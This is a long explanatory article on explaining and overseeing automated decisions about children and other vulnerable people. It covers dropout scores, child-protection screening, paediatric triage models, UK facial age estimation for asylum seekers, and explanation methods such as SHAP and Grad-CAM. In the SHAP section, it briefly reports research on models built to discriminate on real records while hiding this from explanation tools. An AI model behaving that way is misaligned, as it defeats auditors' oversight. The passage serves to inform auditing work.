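# Explaining and Overseeing Automated Decisions About Children and Other Vulnerable People

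## What do explanation and human oversight mean when the decision is about a child?

Hospitals, schools and public agencies use software to score, rank and flag children, and sometimes to decide about them. An automated decision is one that software produces with no human review of the individual case, or only nominal review. Decision support software gives a score, flag or recommendation to a person who then decides. Organisations that use either usually promise to explain the output to those who need to understand it, and to have it overseen by a person who can stop or change it. Both promises are harder to define when the decision is about a child, who rarely asked for it, often cannot legally consent, and mostly depends on adults to object.

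### Four systems, from advice to automation

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9, calculated from more than 40 pieces of information about the pupil, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Schools received a list twice a year with green, yellow or red beside each name, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). The department gave no guidelines on what to do about a red mark, which left that decision to schools.

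Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns county records into a risk score when someone reports a concern about a child. A screener and supervisor then decide whether to investigate. The law requires an investigation of some reports whatever the score. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), staff have discretion over the rest, which include reports of neglect, truancy and substance use by parents. The tool marks some of these reports "auto screen-in", which makes investigation the default, though staff can still decide against it.

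Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) have designed models that would order medical tests before a doctor has seen the child. Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022) built and tested them on the records of 77,219 past emergency visits in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*. A model uses what staff record at triage, where they first sort patients by urgency, to predict whether the child has, say, a wrist fracture. If it predicts one, the software would order a forearm X-ray. A child whom no model flags would wait for a clinician as usual. The hospital has since run such models on current patients in a silent trial, without showing the output to the treating staff, according to SickKids' *Reimagining the future of paediatric care through AI*. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025) reported in March 2025 that the hospital was preparing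 to switch them on.

England's 2020 exam grades are an example of a highly automated decision. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise GCSE and A-level grades based on each school's past results. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

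A system may sit at a different point on this range in use than it does by design. Spanish police keep the final say over the risk ratings of VioGén, a tool for domestic violence cases, yet an external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed the ratings 95% of the time. By contrast, Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the auto screen-in default in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018. The two rates measure somewhat different things, but although both tools count as decision support, only the Allegheny tool appears to work that way in practice. Where staff rely heavily on a tool's output, the EDPS recommends a presumption of automation, under which the organisation should treat the software as if it were acting alone and design its safeguards accordingly.

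Officers who usually agree with a tool may still be exercising judgment. If the tool is right 95% of the time, officers who depart from it in 5% of cases may be catching every error or none. To tell which, one has to know what they did when the tool was wrong. This is studied in research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

The degree of automation also does not determine how much is at stake. Automatically ordering a urine test is less serious than recommending that a family be investigated, although Singh and colleagues point out that collecting urine from a small child may require a catheter.

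### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Apart from the exam algorithm, each of these systems produces a score or probability, and a threshold turns it into a flag, a colour or an order. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, illustrate the consequences with an invented example. An early-warning system assesses 1,000 pupils before a physics exam that 50 of them will fail. It flags 80 pupils, of whom 30 fail and 50 pass. Of the 920 it does not flag, 20 fail and 900 pass.

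The 50 flagged pupils who pass are false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 900 of 950, or 94.7%. A teacher looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right, here 30 of 80, or 37.5%. Overall accuracy is much higher, at 93%, but it means very little because a system that never flagged anyone would score 95%.

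All these figures depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score ranks people before anyone chooses one. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one pupil who fails and one who passes, in which the failing pupil has the higher risk score. The 50 pupils who fail and the 950 who pass form 47,500 such pairs. If the failing pupil has the higher score in 42,750 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

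Every row of the table below is compatible with an AUROC of about 0.90. The second row is the original example. The first and third rows use different thresholds, and their results are invented but plausible. The last row applies the original error rates to a year group in which only 10 pupils fail.

| Case | True cases flagged | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
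|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 10 of 50 | 4 | 20% | 99.6% | 71.4% |
| Original threshold | 30 of 50 | 50 | 60% | 94.7% | 37.5% |
| Low threshold | 45 of 50 | 285 | 90% | 70.0% | 13.6% |
| Original threshold, rarer outcome | 6 of 10 | 52 | 60% | 94.7% | 10.3% |

In the last row, nine flags in ten are wrong, although the software ranks pupils exactly as well as before. This is because about one passing pupil in 19 sets off a false alarm, and there are now 990 passing pupils and only 10 failing ones. Critical illness and other outcomes that institutions most want to catch in children are often similarly rare.

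A model's AUROC alone doesn't show how many children it will miss. The SickKids models for bilirubin tests and forearm X-rays had nearly the same AUROC, 0.99 and 0.98, but at the thresholds the researchers chose, the first caught 90% of the relevant children and the second 10%. The researchers set the thresholds high to avoid needless tests and accepted that the models would miss many children, who would then get ordinary care. That tradeoff is sensible in a waiting room, but it would be a poor one for a dropout warning if pupils without a flag got no help.

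Singh and colleagues write that the models may streamline care for 22.3% of visits, but that is the share of children who had one of the six tests or a related diagnosis. Multiplying the number of children in each group by the share its model would catch gives about 5,900 visits, or under 8% of all visits. A flag also counted as correct if the child had the diagnosis or if a clinician had ordered the test, so the positive predictive value of 0.86 for abdominal ultrasound partly measures agreement with past practice. Only about 11% of the ultrasounds that clinicians ordered had led to an associated diagnosis.

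Human judgement also has a threshold. HealthDay's *Parental Worry IDs Most Cases of Severe Illness in Children and Teens* (2026) describes a Finnish study by Pöyry and colleagues of 2,375 young patients in a paediatric emergency department. Moderate-to-high parental worry had a sensitivity of 91.0% for severe illness and a specificity of 17.5%, which means that parents missed few severely ill children but were also at least moderately worried about more than four in five of the others.

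Research on triage software still tends to report how well the software ranks patients but omit the threshold. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and pooled four on adults, which gave an AUROC of 0.874. They warn that this figure does not establish that software beats conventional triage at the thresholds clinicians would use. Their modelling, which they call exploratory, suggests that software would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. They found only two studies that reported performance for children.

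Even a well-measured positive predictive value is an average over everyone flagged. A pupil just over the threshold may get the same red mark as one far above it. Kieser and colleagues stress that a teacher deciding whether to send one pupil to summer school wants to know how uncertain the prediction is for that pupil.

### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

A parent in Allegheny County might ask how the screening tool works, which calls for an explanation of the system, or why an investigator came to the door, which calls for an explanation of one decision. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, makes a similar distinction. Its "process-based" explanations cover how an organisation designed, tested and governs a system, while "outcome-based" explanations give the reasons for a particular result.

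An explanation of the system has to begin with what the score predicts, but two of Allegheny County's web pages describe the prediction differently. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Another county page gives the predicted event as a later placement in foster care. A child can suffer harm without being placed in foster care, and a placement depends on what officials and courts do as well as what happens at home.

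An explanation of one decision has to cover the human part of it. Where a person decides with the software's help, the ICO expects the organisation to explain how and why that person reached the judgement. If the screener acted on what the caller said, a list of the records that raised the family's score would not explain the visit.

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. In the physics example, such a model might add a weighted mark for knowledge to a weighted mark for problem-solving method, and a teacher could redo the sum by hand. Nobody could do that with the SickKids neural networks, which pass 6,513 inputs through five layers. For these, Singh and colleagues used a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Their method, feature attribution, divides the prediction among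 the inputs, so a clinician can see, for instance, that a mention of possible appendicitis in the triage note pushed the model towards an ultrasound. A model's size matters as much as its type. The researchers also tried logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum and which textbooks usually count as interpretable, but no doctor or parent could follow a sum with 6,513 terms.

Even specialists confuse the terms for explaining automated decisions. Kieser and colleagues presented explainability as the umbrella term, with transparency and interpretability beneath it, and credited the scheme to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. After publication, they added a correction saying that Lipton's umbrella term is interpretability, which he divides into transparency and post-hoc explanations. Sezgin and Boch (2026), in *The pediatric AI readiness framework*, use explainability for the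 extent to which a system can give reasons that people understand, and transparency more broadly, to include a model's limits and uncertainty. Below, "interpretable" describes only a model whose whole calculation a person can follow, and "post-hoc explanation" means an account added afterwards. "Explainability" covers both ways of giving reasons that people can understand. "Transparency" means disclosing that an organisation uses a system, what it uses it for, what data is involved and what errors are known.

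### Who needs an explanation, and what for

A clinician or teacher needs an explanation to check an output before using it. Useful information would show that the output is wrong for this child, such as an outdated record or a child unlike those in the training data. Sezgin and Boch include indications of uncertainty, known limits and the reasons for the output in this category.

Parents and children need a different explanation when they are deciding whether to go ahead with care. In medicine, a parent usually gives permission, and clinicians seek the child's assent, an agreement suited to the child's stage of development. Sezgin and Boch argue that families do not usually need a technical account of the model, which may only confuse them. They should learn whether software contributed to a recommendation, what the software is meant to do, how uncertain it is, how the hospital protects their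 data, and that a clinician remains accountable and can overrule the software.

That list suits consent better than a dispute. To contest a decision, a family needs to know the reasons for it, whom to ask for a review, and what data was used, since the error may be a wrong entry in a record. The ICO's guidance covers all of these and adds another purpose for explanation, which is to let people change their behaviour and get a better result next time. This often fails for children. Pupils in England, for example, could not have changed their school's past exam results.

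A parent normally speaks for the child, but when someone calls child protection about neglect, the parent is also the person under suspicion. The parent and child may want different things from an explanation. Nobody asks either of them for consent before the screener sees the score.

Finally, auditors need evidence about many cases at once. Singh and colleagues compared the urine-test model's errors by sex and age and found a significant difference in false alarms for girls aged 2 to 10. No explanation of a single child's result could have revealed this. They could not compare errors by race or ethnicity because the hospital was not collecting that information at the time.

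### Oversight before, during and after

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Oversight can happen at three points. Before use, people decide whether to deploy a system and where to set its threshold. SickKids, for example, requires its in-house AI service to assess every system intended for clinical care or hospital operations before staff may use it. During a decision, which the EDPS regards as the most consequential stage, a reviewer such as the Allegheny call screener can change the result before it takes effect. Afterwards, auditors can examine patterns of error, and reviewers can hear appeals or check a sample of cases, though the harm may already have happened by then.

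The EDPS also distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight. Oversight is meaningful when the person has a substantive role and improves the quality of decisions, rather than performing a formality. It is effective when it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm or making outcomes fairer. The definitions overlap because both include better decisions, so it is most useful to apply the first to the reviewer's position and the second to results. A screener with time, training and authority has a substantive role but may still be unable to tell a wrong score from a right one, and so provide no real protection. Ofqual's external advisory group lacked a substantive role because it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

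Answering the question about results requires records of what people did with the output and what happened next. Wisconsin's dropout system ran for more than a decade, but nobody systematically collected data on how schools responded to its scores.

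## What makes a person vulnerable to an automated decision?

Laws and ethics codes often define vulnerable people by listing groups, such as children, disabled people and asylum seekers. US rules on research with human subjects, for example, name children, prisoners and people with impaired decision-making capacity, among others. Everyone on the list gets extra safeguards without having to show that they need them. A list is easy to apply, but it treats a toddler and a 17-year-old alike and leaves out an adult who can't read the letter telling her that software has stopped her benefits.

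The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna argued against lists of vulnerable groups in *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009). She described vulnerability as layers that depend on a person's situation, so one person can have several at once and can gain or lose them. A 15-year-old girl at a routine check-up with a well-informed parent has few. If she arrives alone at a foreign hospital and can't speak the language, she has more, though her age hasn't changed.

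On Luna's account, safeguards should match the layer of vulnerability. The girl in the foreign hospital needs an interpreter and someone to speak for her, while a child whose parent is under investigation needs an advocate independent of the parent. But someone has to assess each person's situation, and that is often the institution whose decision is in question. A busy hospital or border post could conclude that a person has no relevant layers and is owed no extra safeguards.

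Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, come close to combining the two accounts. They treat everyone under 18 as an "at-risk" user, but their reason is that developmental, social and institutional conditions expose young people to harm and give them less power than those who control the technology. Combining the accounts also seems sensible in practice, because a list could trigger safeguards automatically, while an assessment of layers could identify which safeguards are right and find people the list misses. But a list is little help when people dispute whether someone belongs on it, as when officials doubt a young asylum seeker's age.

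### Dependence, challenge and refusal

Adults hold most of the information about a child and usually speak for the child. Sezgin and Boch point out that a child's medical data is scattered across parents' reports, school screenings, wearable monitors and the records of several institutions, which makes it easier to link the wrong records. An adult might notice that a record describes somebody else's illness, but a six-year-old probably wouldn't, and the parents may never see what the school wrote down. A child who arrives in a country alone has no parent there to correct errors in the records.

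People also can't easily challenge a decision when they don't understand it or the law limits how they can contest it. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, explains that young asylum seekers in the UK can't appeal the initial decision on their age and can contest it only through judicial review, in which a court examines whether officials acted lawfully. Officers usually make the decision before the young person has consulted a lawyer. Yet when the UK Supreme Court upheld the policy behind these decisions in 2021, it held that the way to deal with errors was to challenge individual decisions, which leaves much of the work of correcting errors to people who are badly placed to do it.

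Many people are also vulnerable because they can't refuse the service. If a supermarket's age-check camera wrongly estimates that a shopper is too young to buy wine, she can show her passport or leave without the wine. An asylum seeker without documents can do neither. Others in a similar position include a child in an emergency department, a pupil who must attend school by law, and the disabled people in Arkansas whose hours of home care depended on the state's software.

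An early label can also affect a child for years. In child protection, an investigation creates county records, and the Allegheny screening tool calculates its scores from those records, so one decision can influence the next. In the asylum system, if officers class a young person as an adult, that person goes into adult accommodation and may face detention. According to Jha, they also lose the right to have a responsible adult present at the asylum interview, as well as the more generous benefit of the doubt owed to children. A 16-year-old wrongly classed as an adult may therefore lose credibility for telling a confused story.

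### Why models are often worse for children

Children make up about 22% of the US population but less than 2% of the data in public medical imaging datasets, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026), which describes an analysis of more than 200 datasets. The shortage is worse than it sounds because children differ so much by age. Suppose a dataset contains scans of 100,000 people, 2,000 of them children, and 1% of the children have the disease that a model should detect. The dataset then includes 20 children with the disease, or about one for each year of childhood. If a developer tests the model on all 20 and it detects 16, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The developer would also have no scans of children with the disease left for training.

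Normal values change with age too. A resting heart rate of 130 beats a minute is normal in a newborn but worryingly high in an adult, so a model trained on adults might raise false alarms about healthy babies. It could also miss sick children. For example, a blood creatinine level of 0.9 milligrams per decilitre is normal in an adult, but in a two-year-old it is about twice the usual upper limit and may be a sign of kidney damage.

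Using an adult model on children is an example of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* (2026) gives the example of an adult model for assessing thyroid nodules. Its specificity in children was only 36%, meaning it wrongly flagged nearly two-thirds of those without the disease. Other adult models may work well on children if what they measure changes little with age, but hospitals can't know this without testing them on children.

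Few medical AI devices are labelled for use in children. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1995 and 2024. Baylor College of Medicine reports that only 42 devices (4.4%) had specific paediatric age labelling, five were exclusively for children, and nearly 60% had no information on patients' ages. *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* cites a higher figure, with 17% of 876 devices labelled for use in children. The two counts probably use different definitions of a paediatric label, and the definition is hard to settle when so many devices state no age range.

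Even a device labelled for children may never have been tested on them. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* reports that developers had validated only 28 of 149 devices with such labels on data that included children. They had validated 22 on adults alone and gave no information about the other 99. These 149 devices seem to be the 17% in the more generous count, since 149 is 17% of 876. Sezgin and Boch cite what is apparently the same result, 19%, as the share of devices whose developers used children's data for training. The difference between training and validation matters because a device trained on adults but tested on children at least has a known error rate in children.

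Adults aren't well served either. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices, but researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). For children, even basic accuracy figures often come from tests on other people.

### Estimating the age of young asylum seekers

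The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, plans to use software that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. Immigration officers who doubt the claimed age of someone without documents already have to decide whether to treat that person as a child. *Facial age estimation* (2026), a Home Office guide to the plan, explains that officers may currently treat the person as an adult without further enquiry only if two of them independently judge that appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest someone "significantly over 18". Otherwise, if doubt remains, the person goes to a local authority as a child for a fuller assessment. The software would give officers an estimated age to compare with their own judgement. The Home Office is testing it with a supplier called Cognitec during 2026 and intends to introduce it at the border in 2027.

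Officers make many mistakes without software. Of the 1,885 people they judged to be adults between July and December 2025, later assessments found that 326 (17%) were children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Another 377 people were still waiting for a decision. Jha cites an inspection of cases from 2023–24 that suggests a much higher error rate. In that sample, local authorities had decided the ages of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. But that figure covers only people who were reassessed, and children are probably more likely than adults to seek reassessment.

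These errors are the best argument for the software, which wouldn't need to be very accurate to improve on the current system. The most useful test would compare officers' decisions with and without the software. However, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, says there is little data on how well facial age estimation works in real-world conditions, particularly around the age of 18.

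### Which children the software gets wrong

In June 2026, Lighthouse Reports, WIRED and The Independent published an investigation based partly on a leaked Home Office evaluation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, said the Home Office had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs. The main results concern an unnamed "best performing supplier", which may or may not be Cognitec. On average, its software estimated that 17-year-olds were over 18. Its average error for males from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For girls from the region, the average error was 4.6 years, so the software could mistake a 14-year-old for an adult. People from Sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025.

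The journalists analysed the performance of Cognitec's software using results from NIST, the US standards agency. The software classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults in webcam photographs taken by US border officers, and more than a third in better photographs from immigration offices. Across all the image sets, it misclassified more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa but less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. The results would presumably be worse for 17-year-olds, who are closer to the threshold.

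Cognitec replied that every algorithm NIST tested shows demographic differences, and that its own differences are small compared with those of similarly accurate software. These differences can shrink. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that another supplier, Innovatrics, brought its average error for East Africans below 3.5 years in one update of NIST's tests.

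### What an average error of three years means at 18

The Home Office says that even the best age-estimation systems have a mean absolute error of around 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. This is the average gap between estimated and real age, in either direction. It is little help in working out how many children a system would class as adults, as an invented example with an error of three years shows.

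Suppose software estimates the ages of 100 people who are exactly 17. It is right about 20 of them, off by two years for 30, by four years for 30 and by six years for 20, and half of the wrong estimates are too high. The mean absolute error is (30 × 2 + 30 × 4 + 20 × 6) ÷ 100, or three years. The 40 estimates that are too high are all at least 19, so a threshold of 18 would class those 40 children as adults.

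If the software added a year to every estimate, the average 17-year-old would appear to be 18, which is close to what the leaked evaluation found. The mean absolute error would rise only from 3.0 to 3.2 years. But the software would now class 60 of the 100 as adults, because the 20 people whose age it had estimated correctly would appear to be 18.

Shops reduce this problem by setting a "challenge age" above the legal limit, often 25, and asking anyone who seems younger for identification. The table below shows the effect of a higher threshold in the example, if officials treated everyone estimated to be at or above it as an adult. The last column applies the original errors to 100 people aged 20.

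| Threshold | 17-year-olds classed as adults | 17-year-olds classed as adults if estimates are a year higher | 20-year-olds classed as children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40 | 60 | 25 |
| 20 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 22 | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| 24 | 0 | 10 | 75 |

A higher threshold protects more children but also means more adults are treated as children. The Home Office regards this as a safeguarding risk too, because those adults may end up in care or at school with children. Mistaking a child for an adult is harder to correct, however, because the child may get a fuller assessment only if somebody disputes the decision. When officers are unsure and treat an adult as a child, a fuller assessment follows anyway.

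Raising the threshold can also make the remaining errors more unequal. In the example, the group with the higher estimates has 1.5 times as many misclassified children as the other group at a threshold of 18, and 2.5 times as many at 22. Lighthouse Reports found the same pattern in Cognitec's results, where a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European of the same age to be classed as an adult at a threshold of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24. The higher threshold would still be safer for both groups, but most of the children still misclassified would come from the groups that the software already misclassifies most often.

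### Whether officers would really decide

The Home Office says that officers will always make the decision. They won't use the software on anyone they already accept as a child, and the Home Office told the journalists that officers will treat people as children when in doubt. It has also commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the tests independently. But its guide gives no threshold for the software and doesn't explain what officers should do when they disagree with the estimate.

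In Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch objects that officers may trust the computer over their own judgement. Even if they don't, seeing the same estimate makes them less independent of each other, and the current rule requires two officers to reach the same view independently. The software isn't a fully separate check on them either, because it estimates age from the same face they see. If hardship has made a 16-year-old look 20 to both officers, the software may well estimate 20 too. In the leaked evaluation, stress and trauma appeared to affect accuracy, but the Home Office couldn't test this systematically or separate it from the effect of poor photographs.

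Critics also object to how the Home Office developed the plan. It disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age estimation days before announcing the software in July 2025. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, told Lighthouse Reports he suspected the Home Office did this because the members "would have been quite damning". The Home Office also refused a freedom of information request for the evaluation that later leaked, saying it needed a "safe space" to debate the issue.

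The critics want different remedies. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, as quoted by EIN, an immigration law news service, says that an estimate should never be the sole or determinative basis for treating a young person as an adult, and should not replace social workers. Jha is less concerned about accuracy than about timing, because the software would help sort people before a social worker has to be involved and usually before they have consulted a lawyer.

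Luna's layers suggest changes that don't depend on a better algorithm. The Home Office could give young people access to a lawyer before the decision and a right of appeal after it. It could also involve trained child experts, which the official inspector of borders and immigration has already urged it to do, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service.

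## How is a model's output explained, and what does the explanation leave out?

A lawyer who wants to challenge a score or a doctor who wants to check one has to find out what produced it. If the model is simple, they can read the calculation. Otherwise they depend on a post-hoc explanation, which varies with the method someone chose to produce it.

### Scores that anyone can add up

Suppose a school offers extra support to any pupil with 50 or more points. It gives two points for each day of absence, 10 for each failed course, 15 for changing school that year and 8 for living in a particular postcode area. A pupil who missed 12 days, failed one course, changed school and lives in that area has 24 + 10 + 15 + 8 = 57 points. The pupil's parent can redo the sum. If she notices that the register should show seven absences, she can work out that the correct score is 47, below the threshold.

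The sum doesn't show whether the points are right. Paediatric intensive care units use similar weighted sums to estimate a child's risk of death from data collected soon after admission. *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence in pediatric medicine* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for one of them, PIM3. Its predecessor, PIM2, now predicts more deaths than occur, and a doctor could follow every step of its calculation without noticing.

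People also call models interpretable when they have only a summary of them. *Explainable AI* (Verhoeven, Bouisaghouane and Hulscher, 2025), a review for paediatric surgeons, uses XGBoost as an example of a model that is transparent by design. But XGBoost combines many decision trees, often hundreds, and no surgeon could follow them all. In the study the review describes, XGBoost ranked the measurements that best predicted children's recovery after spinal surgery, and measures of spinal alignment and the children's self-image ranked highest. That ranking covers all the patients together and doesn't explain the prediction for any one of them.

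### What a readable model revealed about asthma

In the 1990s, US researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, made of readable rules, contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a model that learned from patient records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real. Doctors had sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than the others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withdrawn that care. The researchers decided against using a neural network trained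 on the same records, because it had probably learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the test records contained the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues built a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input and from some pairs of inputs. Doctors can view each contribution as a graph and edit it if it makes no medical sense. The new model also treated asthma as protective, along with chest pain and heart disease, probably for the same reason.

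The graphs helped because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Where experts know less, for example about a rare childhood disease or why pupils leave school, a misleading pattern might look reasonable.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution is the most common way to explain the output of a model that nobody can read. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a popular version called SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

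A hypothetical triage model predicts the probability that a child will need a hospital bed. Its average prediction for all children is 10%, but its prediction for a child with a fever, fast breathing and low oxygen is 70%. Shapley values divide the 60-percentage-point difference among the three signs. Calculating them requires the average prediction when only some of the signs are known.

| What is known about the child | Average prediction |
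|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Fever | 14% |
| Fast breathing | 20% |
| Low oxygen | 30% |
| Fever and fast breathing | 26% |
| Fever and low oxygen | 36% |
| Fast breathing and low oxygen | 56% |
| All three | 70% |

A sign's contribution depends on which signs have already been added. Low oxygen adds 20 percentage points if it is added first (from 10% to 30%) but 44 if it is added last (from 26% to 70%). The method therefore averages each sign's contribution over all six orders in which the signs can be added.

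| Order | Fever adds | Fast breathing adds | Low oxygen adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, breathing, oxygen | 4 | 12 | 44 |
| Fever, oxygen, breathing | 4 | 34 | 22 |
| Breathing, fever, oxygen | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| Breathing, oxygen, fever | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| Oxygen, fever, breathing | 6 | 34 | 20 |
| Oxygen, breathing, fever | 14 | 26 | 20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **8** | **21** | **31** |

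The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those inputs are known. The sum runs over every possible S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For low oxygen, the formula gives (⅓ × 20) + (⅙ × 22) + (⅙ × 36) + (⅓ × 44) = 31.

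Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up a contribution from each input, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The contributions add up exactly to the prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input never loses credit when a change to the model makes it matter more. The proof assumes that everyone agrees on what a missing input means.

Three inputs have only eight combinations, but the number doubles with each added input. The SickKids models have thousands of inputs, so software can't try every combination and has to approximate. An older method, LIME, makes altered copies of the child's record, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Verhoeven and colleagues describe a study of autism diagnosis in children that used both methods, but warn that LIME's explanations can be unstable.

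Even exact Shapley values leave out how the inputs work together. In the example, fast breathing alone adds 10 points and low oxygen alone adds 20, but together they add 46. The combination should worry a doctor most, and the list "8, 21, 31" doesn't show it.

### Why the same input can get different credit

Shapley values depend on what it means for an input to be unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the two usual definitions. One replaces the unknown input with values from other people, regardless of what else is known about the person in question, while the other uses values that are likely given what is known. The two give the same Shapley values only if the inputs are unrelated, which is rare in records about children.

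Suppose a school records both days absent and lessons missed, and the pupils who are often absent are the same ones who miss many lessons. A dropout model uses only absences. It predicts a risk of 30% for the fifth of pupils who are often absent and 10% for everyone else, an average of 14%. For a pupil who is often absent, the explanation divides the 16 points above the average between the two records. Under the first definition, all 16 go to absences. Under the second, each record gets 8, because frequent absence can be inferred from missed lessons.

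Both answers are correct Shapley values, but the second could mislead a parent who wants to dispute the score. Correcting the lesson register wouldn't change the score, because the model ignores that register. The first answer is better for her purpose, but it could change if the school retrained the model. The new model might make identical predictions using missed lessons instead of absences, and all 16 points would then move to the other record.

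The first definition also produces pupils who can't exist, such as one who was absent all term but missed no lessons. The training data contained no such pupils, so the model's predictions for them mean little. A dishonest developer could exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe research by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated when given real people's records but not when given the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. An auditor who looked only at the explanations would have missed the discrimination.

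An explanation also depends on the comparison group. If the average patient used for comparison is an adult, the explanation may attribute much of a prediction to a newborn's normal heart rate simply because that rate would be unusual in an adult. A children's hospital should therefore compare each child with others of a similar age, and state that it has done so.

### Causes of the score and causes of the problem

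An attribution describes the model, not what made the child ill or what will make a pupil drop out. In the triage example, low oxygen contributed the most to the prediction. If a nurse gave the child oxygen, the reading would improve and the predicted risk might fall, but the infection would remain.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric* (Salih, Menegaz and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about prevention. Even if an explanation shows that a factor affects a prediction about a child's wellbeing, changing that factor won't necessarily help the child. The paper also warns against applying explanations from adult models to children. Childhood asthma, for example, is more common in boys, while adult asthma is more common in women and has different risk factors, so an adult model's explanation could be wrong for a child even if its diagnosis was right.

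Sarpong and Commey found published studies that claimed an input had caused a prediction, or that raising the input by one unit would change the prediction by the input's attribution. A standard attribution supports neither claim. To show that better attendance reduces dropout, a school would need a trial or another study designed to measure causes.

### Heat maps

For X-rays and other images, the explanation is often a coloured map of the regions that influenced the prediction. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. The last layer of detectors produces a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image a particular pattern appears.

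To explain why a network predicted a wrist fracture, Grad-CAM uses grids from inside the network, each recording how strongly one pattern appears in different parts of the X-ray. It calculates how much the fracture score would change if each cell in a grid became slightly stronger, and averages these changes to get the grid's weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the X-ray. Suppose one pattern's grid has a weight of 2 and another's has a weight of −1. A cell over the wrist where the pattern strengths are 3 and 1 gets (2 × 3) − 1 = 5 and lights up. A cell where they are 0 and 4 gets −4, which is set to zero, so it stays dark.

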